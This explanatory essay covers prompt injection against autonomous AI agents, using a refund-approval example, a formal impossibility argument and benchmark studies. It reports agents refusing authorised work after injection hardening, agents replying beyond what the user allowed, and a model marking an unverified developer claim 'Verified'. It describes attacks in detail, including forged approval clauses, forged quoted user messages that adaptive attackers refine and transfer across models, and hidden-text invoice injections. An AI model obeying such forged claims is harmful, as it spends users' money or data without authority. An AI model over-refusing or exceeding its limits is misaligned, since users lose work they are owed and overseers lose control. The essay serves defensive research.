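# Over-compliance and under-compliance in autonomous AI agents that cannot verify what they are told

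## What an unattended agent can know about a request

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. It might read an inbox, update records and make payments. A fully autonomous agent has no person to consult when it decides. It has only its context, which is everything it can observe at the time: instructions, messages, files, memory and tool outputs. Much of this is claims about who sent a message or authorised a payment, which the agent often cannot check.

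Suppose an organisation uses such an agent to pay travel refunds and has told it to pay any claim that the department head has approved. The organisation is the agent's user, meaning the party it acts for. The agent receives an email asking for a refund, with the assurance that "this request has been approved by the department head". This example email is from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026). The trip may have happened and the receipts may add up, and the only point in dispute is whether the department head approved the claim.

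If the agent pays and the head never approved, the organisation has lost money on a claim it didn't agree to cover, possibly to a fraudster. This is over-compliance, which means acting on a request that was not in fact appropriate or authorised. If the agent disregards the clause and the head did approve, an employee goes without money the organisation owes them, and the agent has failed at its job. This is under-compliance, which means blocking or ignoring a request that was in fact appropriate and authorised. Both definitions depend on what really happened, so a careful agent can commit either error even when its decision looked sensible given its context.

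### Where the text came from

A clerk handling the same email would have heard the refund policy from a manager and would see the email in a mail program. A language model receives both in a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words). The application running the model builds this sequence from the user's instructions, the emails, the files and the tool results, and adds tags to mark which part is which.

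The tags are weaker than they look, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A programmer can guarantee that a database never runs a stored value as a command, because the database engine treats the two differently. A language model has no such internal division and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

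*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much a model relies on tags to identify who is speaking. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, using identical passages inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening that included text in the style of the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifiers gave this text an 85% probability of being reasoning when it had the correct tags, 83% when it had no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside tags that mark the user's words, so style had more influence than the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where they measured the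 most.

Better labelling may well improve this. The application usually knows which text came from which source, and *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building that knowledge into the model, so that a token's origin limits how it can influence the output. Even with perfect labels, though, the refund agent would know for certain that the clause about the department head came from an outside email, but not whether she approved the refund. A label identifies only the channel, and the email can contain only a claim that she approved it.

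### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a version of this problem in computer security. It tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

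The compiler had one authority from the user who ran it and another from the company, and it had no way to mark which one it was using for each task. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves. The refund agent could become one. It can move money because its user gave it access to payments, which the sender of the email doesn't have. If the clause is false and the agent pays, the sender has used the agent's authority.

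In prompt injection, a third party plants content that leads a language-model agent to do something its user did not authorise. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the confused deputy problem in agent form. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" because he expects no fix to remove the weakness altogether.

Hardy's early attempts at a fix failed. Whenever Tymshare changed its rules for opening files, loosening them made secure programs insecure and tightening them broke legitimate ones. The rule eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred to use a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Under that system, a user who wants output in a certain file must hand over the capability for it, which they can't do unless they hold it, whereas the refund email gives the agent only text.

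### "Never follow instructions found in data"

The prevailing defence against prompt injection treats the user's text as instructions and everything else as data, and the agent does not follow instructions found in data. This is the right idea for simple attacks. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the agent has no reason to obey it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating data from instructions makes sense for simple uses.

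The refund email is harder because the disputed clause makes a factual claim rather than giving an order, and the user's own instruction makes that claim important. If the rule is read strictly, so that nothing in an outside email may affect whether the agent pays, the agent will reject every emailed approval, including the true ones. A looser reading lets the agent take facts from emails as long as it takes orders only from its user, but then forged approvals get through, because they are also factual claims. The rule doesn't help the agent tell true approvals from forged ones, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this dilemma into a proof about any agent that faces two situations it cannot distinguish.

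Much office work requires acting on data from third parties, such as a supplier's new price, a customer's choice between two dates, or a notice from the legal department that a permission has expired. An agent that did not change course in response would be useless or harmful. If it ignores the legal department's notice on the principle that emails are only data, it will go on acting under an authority it no longer has, which is over-compliance caused by a rule meant to prevent it.

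People who advise always treating external content as data tend to recommend other safeguards too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda recommends this rule along with human approval for payments and changes to vendor details. A fully autonomous agent has nobody to give that approval.

Siu and colleagues have evidence that an agent shouldn't rely on the requested action alone to recognize an attack. One of them reviewed every injection task in two benchmarks, 27 in AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and 18 in WASP, which covers GitLab and Reddit. For each task, the reviewer tried to construct an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action, and found one for all 45. Changing the recipient of a recurring payment is an attack in AgentDojo, but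 a tenant might also request it when a new company takes over the building. Deleting a particular file could be sabotage or tidying up. Even a request to transfer $30,000 in pieces of under $10,000 could come from a house buyer who is moving a down payment and has to stay under a daily limit.

One person did this review by looking for innocent explanations, and someone who looks hard enough can usually find one. The review also doesn't measure how common the innocent cases are. A bank would still be right to double-check the $30,000. So the kind of action is still evidence about whether to go ahead, and rare or destructive actions deserve more suspicion. But a list of forbidden actions isn't enough on its own, because every entry would sometimes block something the user wanted. Such a list would help the refund agent even less, because its job is to pay refunds.

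### The five parameters of a request

When the wording and the action don't settle the matter, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's symptoms to a specialist but not to an advertiser, though the information is the same.

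*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every flow of information by five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. A description that omits any of them is ambiguous. The transmission principle is the condition under which the flow may happen, such as the subject's consent or a judge's warrant. Nissenbaum cites a US health privacy rule that closely resembles the refund case. Under that rule, a provider may disclose psychotherapy notes to a patient only with the prior approval of the patient's psychiatrist. The provider is the sender, the patient is both recipient and subject, the notes are the information type, and the psychiatrist's approval is the transmission principle.

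Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the scheme from disclosing information to taking actions in general. In their version, the transmission principle corresponds to the user's delegation, which is whatever the user has permitted the agent to do, stated or implied. The table gives the value of each parameter for the refund email.

| Parameter | Question | If the request is genuine | What the agent can observe |
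|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The employee who made the trip | A name and address on the email |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action? | The same employee, through their bank account | An account number in the email |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The organisation, whose money it is, and the employee | The email's account of the trip |
| Information type | What action or transfer does the request involve? | A refund of one trip's costs | An amount and some receipts |
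| Transmission principle | Under what authority may the agent act? | The department head's approval, which the user made a condition | The clause "approved by the department head" |

Whoever wrote the email supplied nearly everything in the right-hand column, and one false entry is enough to cause harm. If the account number belongs to someone else, the same trip with the same genuine approval becomes a theft. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that many attacks that look different all work by supplying a false value for one of the parameters, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true.

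The scheme is most useful when somebody knows the norm. In the refund case, the user stated it. If the user had only said "deal with the refunds", the agent would have had to guess whether it needed approval and from whom. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises this as a general difficulty, since one agent may work across many contexts whose norms are hard to list in advance. Researchers still disagree about whether contextual integrity needs to be revised, supplemented or replaced for such systems.

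### False facts and contested judgments

The agent may be unable to find out who sent the email or whether the department head approved the refund. Both questions still have factual answers, and at least the department head knows the answer to the second.

Suppose the sender instead admits that the head is on leave and hasn't approved anything, and adds that the employee can't pay the rent until the refund arrives. Even if all of this is true, the agent would still have to judge whether paying early serves its user. A manager might want the money to go out today, while an auditor would want it to wait. Nissenbaum separates this evaluation from the five parameters. It weighs the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context, and she concedes that people often disagree about those purposes. There may also be no norm to apply, which Nissenbaum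 and Shvartzshnaider call a lacuna in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. This would happen if the head's deputy had signed the claim and the refund policy did not mention deputies.

An attacker can try to influence an agent's judgment as well as its view of the facts. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the user may lose the account. Part of this is a factual claim that a record could confirm or refute, and the rest is an appeal to the user's interests, which is a good one if the story is true. The boundary between facts and judgments is therefore blurry in practice, but it still matters because it limits what checking can achieve. An agent can call the department head to find out whether she approved, but it can't look up whether the organisation would rather bend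 its rule than leave an employee short, unless someone there has already decided.

### A message that worked half the time

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes a real attack email from 2025 that outside researchers had reported to the company. The email looks like a friendly follow-up from a colleague about a restructuring. It lists several chores, most of them dull, including finding an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox. Further down, it claims that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles from approved compliance systems, and gives a web address where the assistant should submit the details. In testing, the attack worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time when the user had asked it to research the day's emails and check every source about a new-employee process.

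The email gives false values for the parameters. It presents a stranger as a colleague and the stranger's web address as a compliance system, and its claim of full authorisation serves the same purpose as "approved by the department head". The user's request made things worse by sending the agent to look for this sort of material. The 50% applies to one email and one user request, so it isn't a general failure rate. The attack closely resembles one that the security company Radware described in *ShadowLeak* (September 2025), which also gives a success rate of roughly half for a simple version. OpenAI had confirmed and fixed the vulnerability by the time Radware published it.

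Similar messages have followed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Trustmi Identifies Two Emerging Payment Fraud Threats in First Half of 2026* (2026) lists fabricated approvals among new payment-fraud techniques. Mascellino reports that in October 2026 Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the AI summarising the inbox to add a fake priority task of changing the vendor's payment details. OpenAI compares spotting such messages to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, so it puts much of its effort into limiting the harm from successful attacks.

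The outward signs of a trustworthy sender may not help an agent much. Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign, of unknown size, that targeted both employees and their AI assistants. The sample email came from a public-sector domain, had a trusted spam score, and showed the recipient's own mailbox as the sender.

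## Why no rule can avoid both errors

An organisation worried about forged approvals could give its refund agent a stricter rule, such as ignoring approvals that arrive by email, or paying small claims and refusing large ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They made the argument in prose in May 2026 and added a formal statement and proof in a November revision.

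The first half of the argument concerns facts. An attacker can supply a false value for any of the five parameters. For example, a forged quotation from the user gives a false sender, and an invented company policy gives a false transmission principle. A defender who makes the agent reject all such claims will also block the true ones, as with the emailed approvals.

In the second half, the agent is assumed to have every parameter right. An attacker can still argue that acting would serve the user's interests, as in the email about the waiting client. An agent that ignores such appeals will also ignore honest ones.

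A single theorem can cover both halves because in each, the right answer depends on a fact the agent can't see, such as whether the head approved or whether there is a client.

### One observation, two states of the world

Theorem A.1, in the paper's appendix, starts from the set Ω of possible states of the world. Each state specifies every fact relevant to the request, including facts the agent never sees, such as who typed the email. A ground-truth norm labels an action as appropriate or inappropriate in each state. For the refund agent, the norm is the user's policy, so paying is appropriate only in states where the department head approved the claim.

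The agent doesn't see the state itself. It runs whatever checks it has and ends up with an observation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write V for the checks and include their budget in it, so a check that the agent can't afford to run doesn't count. In state w the agent observes

O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w)),

where z_V(w) is the verified information and u_V(w) is the unverified information. If the refund agent can confirm that the claimant is on the payroll, that fact belongs to z. The clause about the department head belongs to u.

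Some states are attack-feasible, meaning an attacker could bring them about without contradicting any verified evidence. The attacker can write anything in the email but can't alter the result of a check. So an outsider may well pose as an employee, but only as one listed on the payroll.

The last component is the policy, which assigns each observation a probability of acting. A policy could be a one-line rule or a large language model, since both turn what the agent observes into a decision.

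An indistinguishable pair is two states that give the agent the same observation, although the action is appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other. In the genuine state, the head approved the refund. In the attack state, she didn't, and someone forged the clause. Let p be the probability that the agent pays when it makes this observation. The proof is short:

1. The observation is the same in both states, so the agent pays with probability p in both.
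2. In the attack state, paying is over-compliance, and its probability is p. In the genuine state, blocking is under-compliance, and its probability is 1 − p.
3. The two probabilities add up to p + (1 − p) = 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

For the refund email, three choices of p give these results:

| Probability of paying | Chance of paying the forged claim | Chance of blocking the genuine claim | Sum |
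|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A forger can write the same email that carries an employee's real approval. An agent that always pays when it receives such an email will therefore pay forgers as well as serve employees, while one that never pays will avoid this forgery but fail every employee whose approval arrives this way.

### Coin tosses and cleverer models

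The middle row shows a randomised policy, which only divides the same total between the two errors. Randomising does help in some other security problems, because the attacker can't predict what the defender will do.

Repeated attempts don't change this. Suppose the agent pays with probability 0.3, forgets each refusal, and receives the email up to five times. A forger gets at least one payment with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, while an equally persistent honest employee goes unpaid with probability of about 17%. The two error rates still add up to 100% because the agent can't tell the forger's emails from the employee's.

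A more capable model would catch many forgeries that a weaker one misses, but the theorem would still apply to it. The model might notice that a receipt is dated before the trip, or that the head's job title is out of date. Those forged emails differ from genuine ones, and the weaker model overlooks the difference. The theorem concerns observations that are identical, so there is no difference for any model to notice. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of groups of agents that pass messages to each other, describes the same limit for cryptographic proofs. An agent can reason about a defect that shows up in its text input, but it can't infer that a proof is invalid if the text contains no sign of it.

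The model could question the sender instead, but it can end up accepting a claim without evidence. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) examines a case in which a user claims to be the model's developer, and the model correctly replies that it can't verify this. The user then asks it to devise a test. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as evidence, marks the answers and returns a verdict of "Verified", all without any authenticated evidence. Questions are useful when the agent has the right answers from a reliable source and an impostor doesn't, but that source gives the agent a new way to check the claim, which it previously lacked.

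Corollary A.2 concerns changes to the set of checks. A new check may let the agent distinguish two states that used to look the same, in which case the bound no longer applies to that pair. It still applies to any pair that the new checks fail to separate. If the refund agent gains access to a list of approvals, the forged clause alone no longer works, but an attacker who has taken over the head's account can add a false entry to the list. So changing the checks removes the tradeoff only if some practical set of checks leaves no indistinguishable pair.

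### From one pair to a whole inbox

Exact pairs are an extreme case. Forged emails usually differ somewhat from genuine ones on average, and an agent can use those differences. A standard result from hypothesis testing, which isn't part of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper, gives the best the agent can do.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Take one distribution for what the agent observes when a request is genuine and another for what it observes when the request is forged. Then the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is

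1 − (total variation distance between genuine and forged messages).

If the agent acts on all messages of a given type, it acts on the share of forgeries that are of that type. If it blocks them, it blocks the share of genuine messages that are of that type. It must accept one of these errors for each type, and the best it can do is choose the smaller share. Added up over all types, the smaller shares equal 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of forged and genuine messages. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, includes a derivation.

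Here is an example with invented figures, in which the refund agent can tell three types of email apart:

| What the agent observes | Share of genuine emails | Share of forged emails | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company address and correct claim number | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Company address, no claim number | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Outside address | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The smaller shares add up to 50%, so the total variation distance is 0.5. The agent minimizes the sum of its two error rates by paying only the first type. It then pays 20% of forgeries and blocks 30% of genuine claims, for a sum of 50%. If it also pays the second type, it blocks only 10% of genuine claims but pays 50% of forgeries, and the sum rises to 60%. The agent can avoid both errors only if the two distributions don't overlap.

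If the forgers study real claims and shift their emails to 50%, 30% and 20% across the three types, the minimum rises from 50% to 80%. If they match the genuine shares exactly, it reaches 100%, which is the theorem's result for a single pair. Better checks lower the minimum. If the agent could look up half the claims of each type in a reliable record, it would make no errors on that half, and with the original figures the minimum would fall to 25%.

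The bound applies to the sum of the two error rates, so it does not depend on how common forgeries are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 emailed claims are forged. The rule with the smallest sum makes 299 mistakes, paying 2 forged claims and blocking 297 genuine ones, while an agent that pays every claim makes 10. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which neither the bound nor the theorem takes into account.

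### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes two situations that the agent can't tell apart, but it doesn't show that every deployment contains such a pair. If the department head records each approval in a ledger that only she can write to, and the agent reads the ledger, it can tell a genuine approval from a forged clause, so the proof doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this. They deny that defences are futile and list ways to resolve the ambiguity, including cryptographic attestation, asking the user and comparing claims with outside records.

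*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes an agent design that might look like a counterexample. Risky tools stay locked until certain authorisation variables are set, such as one recording that the recipient is confirmed. Only trusted sources can set these variables, using verified metadata or an explicit action by the user. The text of an email can't set them, so planted content can't unlock a tool. The defence fails if designers let an email's body confirm a recipient.

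In the theorem's terms, this design sets p to 0 whenever no trusted source has confirmed the approval. It eliminates over-compliance on forged clauses but always under-complies on true ones that arrive only by email. The organisation can make the second error rare by announcing that only approvals in the ledger count. An emailed approval without a ledger entry then no longer satisfies the policy, so the agent is right to block it. This is a good reason not to conclude from the theorem that every agent faces the tradeoff, because users can sometimes avoid it by changing the norm. However, staff must then use the ledger, and anyone who forgets will have to wait for their money.

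Verifying one fact may still leave others unverified. A ledger entry can establish that the head approved the claim, but not that the trip took place or that the bank account belongs to the employee. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* gives a similar caution about its own cryptographic defence. If signers are honest and their keys are independent, colluding agents below the point where the proofs are made can't forge a valid authorisation, but a valid proof is "not evidence of claim truth".

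The theorem also assumes that each state has one right answer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that reasonable people disagree about real norms, and that norms vary between cultures and organisations. If a manager and an auditor know all the facts about the employee who can't pay the rent and still disagree about paying early, no hidden fact separates two states, and the proof does not apply. The agent might still displease someone whatever it does, but the cause would be their disagreement rather than a fact it couldn't see.

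Finally, the model has only two outcomes, acting and not acting. An agent that holds a payment for a day while it waits for more evidence has not acted that day. If the claim was genuine, the delay counts as under-compliance, just as a permanent refusal would, although most employees would mind the delay much less.

### Are there always more pairs?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theorem to agents in general by adding a premise, which they argue for but don't prove. The premise is that the contexts an attacker can construct are open-ended, while each way of verifying claims covers only a subset of them. They conclude that a fully autonomous agent will always face the tradeoff.

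An attacker can word a false claim of approval in infinitely many ways, but the agent can reject them all by checking the ledger. To succeed, the attacker needs a claim that no check covers and that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Whether such a claim exists depends on the agent's job. If an agent may pay only invoices that match a purchase order, and only to an account already on file, hardly anything in a stranger's email could bear on whether to pay.

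The premise is far more plausible for an agent with a broad job. An assistant that handles an executive's whole inbox will receive claims about clients, deadlines, family emergencies and earlier conversations, and nobody could set up a check for each in advance. Many of those claims should also affect what the assistant does. So the premise probably holds for general-purpose assistants and fails for some narrow agents, and a designer has to check whether it holds for a given deployment.

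The paper's wording has shifted in the same direction. Its title has always included the hedge that agents "may always fall" for prompt injections, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian changed "impossibility result" in an earlier abstract to "impossibility argument" in the November version. "Argument" is more accurate, even though the November version adds the formal proof, because the proof covers only a single pair and the general conclusion still depends on the informal premise.

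Some readers took the stronger meaning early on. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a blog post from June, counted the May version as one of two "formal proofs" that nobody can fully solve prompt injection in agents, although Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had written that they were arguing "informally". Nobody seems to have published a full reply to their argument so far.

### Other limits on filtering

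Several other teams have proved limits on defences for language models. Their proofs rest on different assumptions, and so each has different ways out.

The other proof in the June blog post is from Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*. They study wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that a wrapper can't make every output safe if it is continuous (it treats similar prompts similarly), it leaves safe prompts unchanged, and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece). Continuity forces such a wrapper to also leave unchanged some prompts on the edge of the safe region, which are exactly at the danger threshold. To show that some prompts beyond the threshold also stay unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues further assume that the danger rises steeply enough near the edge. They checked the theory by computer in the proof language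 Lean.

Bhatt and colleagues make clear that the result doesn't apply to blocklists, classifiers that reject a prompt outright, output filters, changes in training or human review. It therefore doesn't cover a hard rule against paying emailed claims, but the indistinguishable pair still applies to that rule, with p = 0.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, use total variation distance to study a different question, which is how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representations whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − d)/2, where d is the distance between the two distributions of representations. At the input layer these distributions must overlap, because a word like "the" has the same representation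 wherever it comes from. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that they also overlap in later layers, where the model has taken context into account.

Engineers could avoid this limit by building systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which an outside program decides whether to allow each tool call. Pant and colleagues exempt both designs. Neither would let the refund agent verify whether the department head approved.

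*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt filter can fail if it runs significantly faster than the model it protects. The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also prove that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even if it runs for longer than the model.

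This is close to an indistinguishable pair, but the harmful instruction is in the prompt, so a filter with more time could find it. More computation on the refund email can't reveal whether the department head approved the refund, because the email doesn't contain that information.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines when a guard that inspects a model's outputs can block every forbidden one and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string of text, such a guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrasings, but not for an idealised ban on programs that would do something harmful when run, for the same reason that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. For such a policy, every guard that blocks all forbidden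 outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Even a randomised guard gives the wrong verdict on some output with probability at least 1/2.

That figure matches the one in Theorem A.1, but the reasons differ. Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings. No such set can express the refund policy, because the same email is acceptable in one state of the world and unacceptable in another. They also stress that their theorem puts no lower bound above zero on the average error, because a guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that hardly ever occur. Similarly, Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, but people still find virus scanners useful.

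Amer and colleagues also recommend controlling an agent's actions where they leave the system instead of judging the text that requests them. A monitor that sees every action before it happens can enforce a ban on a named set of actions without error. For example, it could block all of the refund agent's payments above $500. It couldn't reliably enforce a ban on unapproved refunds, because an approved refund and an unapproved one can be the same action.

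## Measuring both errors in current agents

An approved refund and an unapproved one can be the same payment, so a fair test of a refund agent has to include both. Many security tests include only the unapproved kind and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the agent to do something its user did not authorise. An agent that never pays refunds would get the best possible score, 0%, on such a test.

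In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a reviewer that had to allow each action before it could go ahead. They tested several formats for the reviewer's answers on 80 lawful requests and 80 forbidden ones. Two of the formats let no forbidden request through, so both had an attack success rate of 0%. The reviewer allowed 71 of the lawful requests with the first format but only 10 with the second, mostly because it kept producing text that the surrounding program couldn't parse and therefore blocked. With the second format, the reviewer denied only 22 of the forbidden requests, and formatting errors stopped the other 58.

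### Holding the action fixed

AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark by Jing and colleagues, has fifty scenarios designed to expose such reviewers. Each scenario fixes every detail of one operation, including the amount and the recipient, and places it in four contexts, two with valid permission and two without. For example, a refund might go out under an active delegation in one context, while in another the manager has already withdrawn that delegation. A reviewer that always allows the operation gets half the contexts wrong, and so does one that always blocks it. Three people with security experience independently labelled all 200 contexts and agreed on 186.

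Several other benchmarks from the second half of 2026 use similar designs. *AgentBoundary* (2026) builds families of four tasks with the same tools and workflow, including tasks that look risky but come with the permission that makes them acceptable. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) has 106 workplace scenarios, and the right answer is to proceed in 56 of them. It criticizes tests that give credit only for tasks completed within policy, because an agent that wrongly declines a task gets the same score as one that crashes. *DelegationBench* (2026) also uses matched pairs, and it treats asking for permission and asking for information as separate responses from refusing.

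According to *DelegationBench*'s summary of earlier work, the models in AgentBoundary blocked unauthorised actions well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. In SteerBench-Work, models that judged a proposed action held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. The summary also lists studies in which coding agents often went beyond vague instructions. These findings may be compatible, because a model might be stricter when judging an action than when in the middle of a task. Few of the studies measured both errors on the same scenarios, as DelegationBench does.

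### One clause in an email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. The colleague adds in one version that company policy has pre-authorised the reader's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and in the other that an automated reply would be fine.

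The assistant then reads each email under two instructions from its user. In the restrictive one, the user asks only for something like a summary of the inbox, and in the permissive one, the user asks the assistant to reply and confirm receipt. The assistant should reply only under the permissive instruction, whichever clause the email contains. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this test because the agent can read the user's instruction, which determines the correct action, so a careful agent could score perfectly.

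Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first checked whether injection detectors, which are small classifiers that score text for signs of an attack, could pick out the emails that claimed authority. They measured the AUROC of two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen email with the claim higher than a randomly chosen email without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

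This result is less surprising given that the instructions for writing the emails banned phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which detectors learn to look for, and required both versions to mention the assistant. Even a detector with a perfect score wouldn't have solved the problem, since it would have flagged true claims of authority along with false ones.

In the next test, two models received the emails while acting as the assistant. They were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection. The table shows the share of emails each model replied to.

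| User's instruction | Clause in the email | Right share | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Neutral | 0% | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Restrictive | Claims authority | 0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Permissive | Neutral | About 100% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Permissive | Claims authority | About 100% | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, the model trained against injection, did worse than Llama on emails that claim authority. Llama's two error rates add up to 56.3% (54.0% unauthorised replies and 2.3% missing ones), while SecAlign's add up to 88.4%. An agent that ignored its user's instruction altogether would have error rates totalling 100%, so SecAlign came close to replying regardless of what the user had asked for.

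False claims of authority caused few of these errors, which came mainly from not treating the user's instruction as a limit. Llama replied without permission to about half the emails that made no such claim, and adding the claim raised that rate by only about four percentage points.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have taught it to resist only the typical wording of attacks, or may have been based on the assumption that an agent should never act on outside content. That assumption would clash with their system prompt, the standing instructions to the assistant, which allowed it to reply under some conditions. They didn't test either explanation. The system prompt also encouraged sending by telling the assistant to reply directly when appropriate, without asking first, and by counting ordinary communication norms as a reason to reply. Confirming receipt of a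 draft is a mild mistake, and Llama 3.3 is an old model. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but they show that training against injection can make a model worse at following its user's limits.

It can also cause the opposite problem. *The Autonomy Tax*, a paper discussed in *SteerBench-Work*, reports that agents hardened against injection began to refuse legitimate tool operations.

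Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave both models 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge, hidden in ordinary emails. The models had to summarise the emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, so their attack success rates were the same. But Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so a user relying on SecAlign would not have been alerted to almost half the attacks.

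### Attacks that adapt to the agent

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, handled the paired emails much better, sending an unauthorised reply in only one of 150 randomly chosen scenarios (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had the same model write new attacks against itself. The attacker could read the target's system prompt, and after each failure a judge model explained what had gone wrong before the attacker tried again. For each scenario, the attacker had three independent runs of up to 15 emails, and one unauthorised reply in any run counted as a success. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

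The attacker could make up to 45 attempts per scenario, but persistence explains only part of the jump, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The kind of claim mattered more. In the original emails, the sender typically asserted that the assistant had authorisation, which the model could recognise as a third party's claim. Most successful attacks instead forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the thread, so the permission seemed to come directly from the user. The researchers' instructions to the attacker had recommended this approach.

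The attacker also adjusted the scope of the forged permission. In one run, the target wouldn't send a formal confirmation for an audit based on a vague permission for routine replies, but it did once the forged permission covered that type of message. The attacker exploited this way of reading permissions, which is sensible when the permission is real.

The most effective of these emails also worked, unchanged, on models that the attacker had never tried. They succeeded 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

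This experiment measured only over-compliance. A user might really have told a colleague that the assistant handles such confirmations, and that message, when quoted, could look the same as the forged one. An agent that ignored all quoted permissions would probably have done very well in the test, but it would have wrongly refused that colleague's request. Unlike the paired emails, these attacks are close to the theorem's indistinguishable pairs, at least for an agent that can't look up the original message.

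In a further experiment, the attacker could argue only that replying would serve the user or other people, and could not invent any permission. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. Typical arguments were that everyone else had already confirmed, that the user would lose something if the agent didn't reply, or that the reply was a formality any assistant would handle.

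Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the 79.0% as illustrative rather than a firm measurement. The attacker didn't reliably keep to its rules, and some of the successful emails still claimed that the user had agreed. Breaking the rules could also backfire. In one run the attacker nearly succeeded by stressing urgency, but then instead invented a standing arrangement with the user. The target replied that it had no record of one and became more cautious.

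### Two requests in one thread

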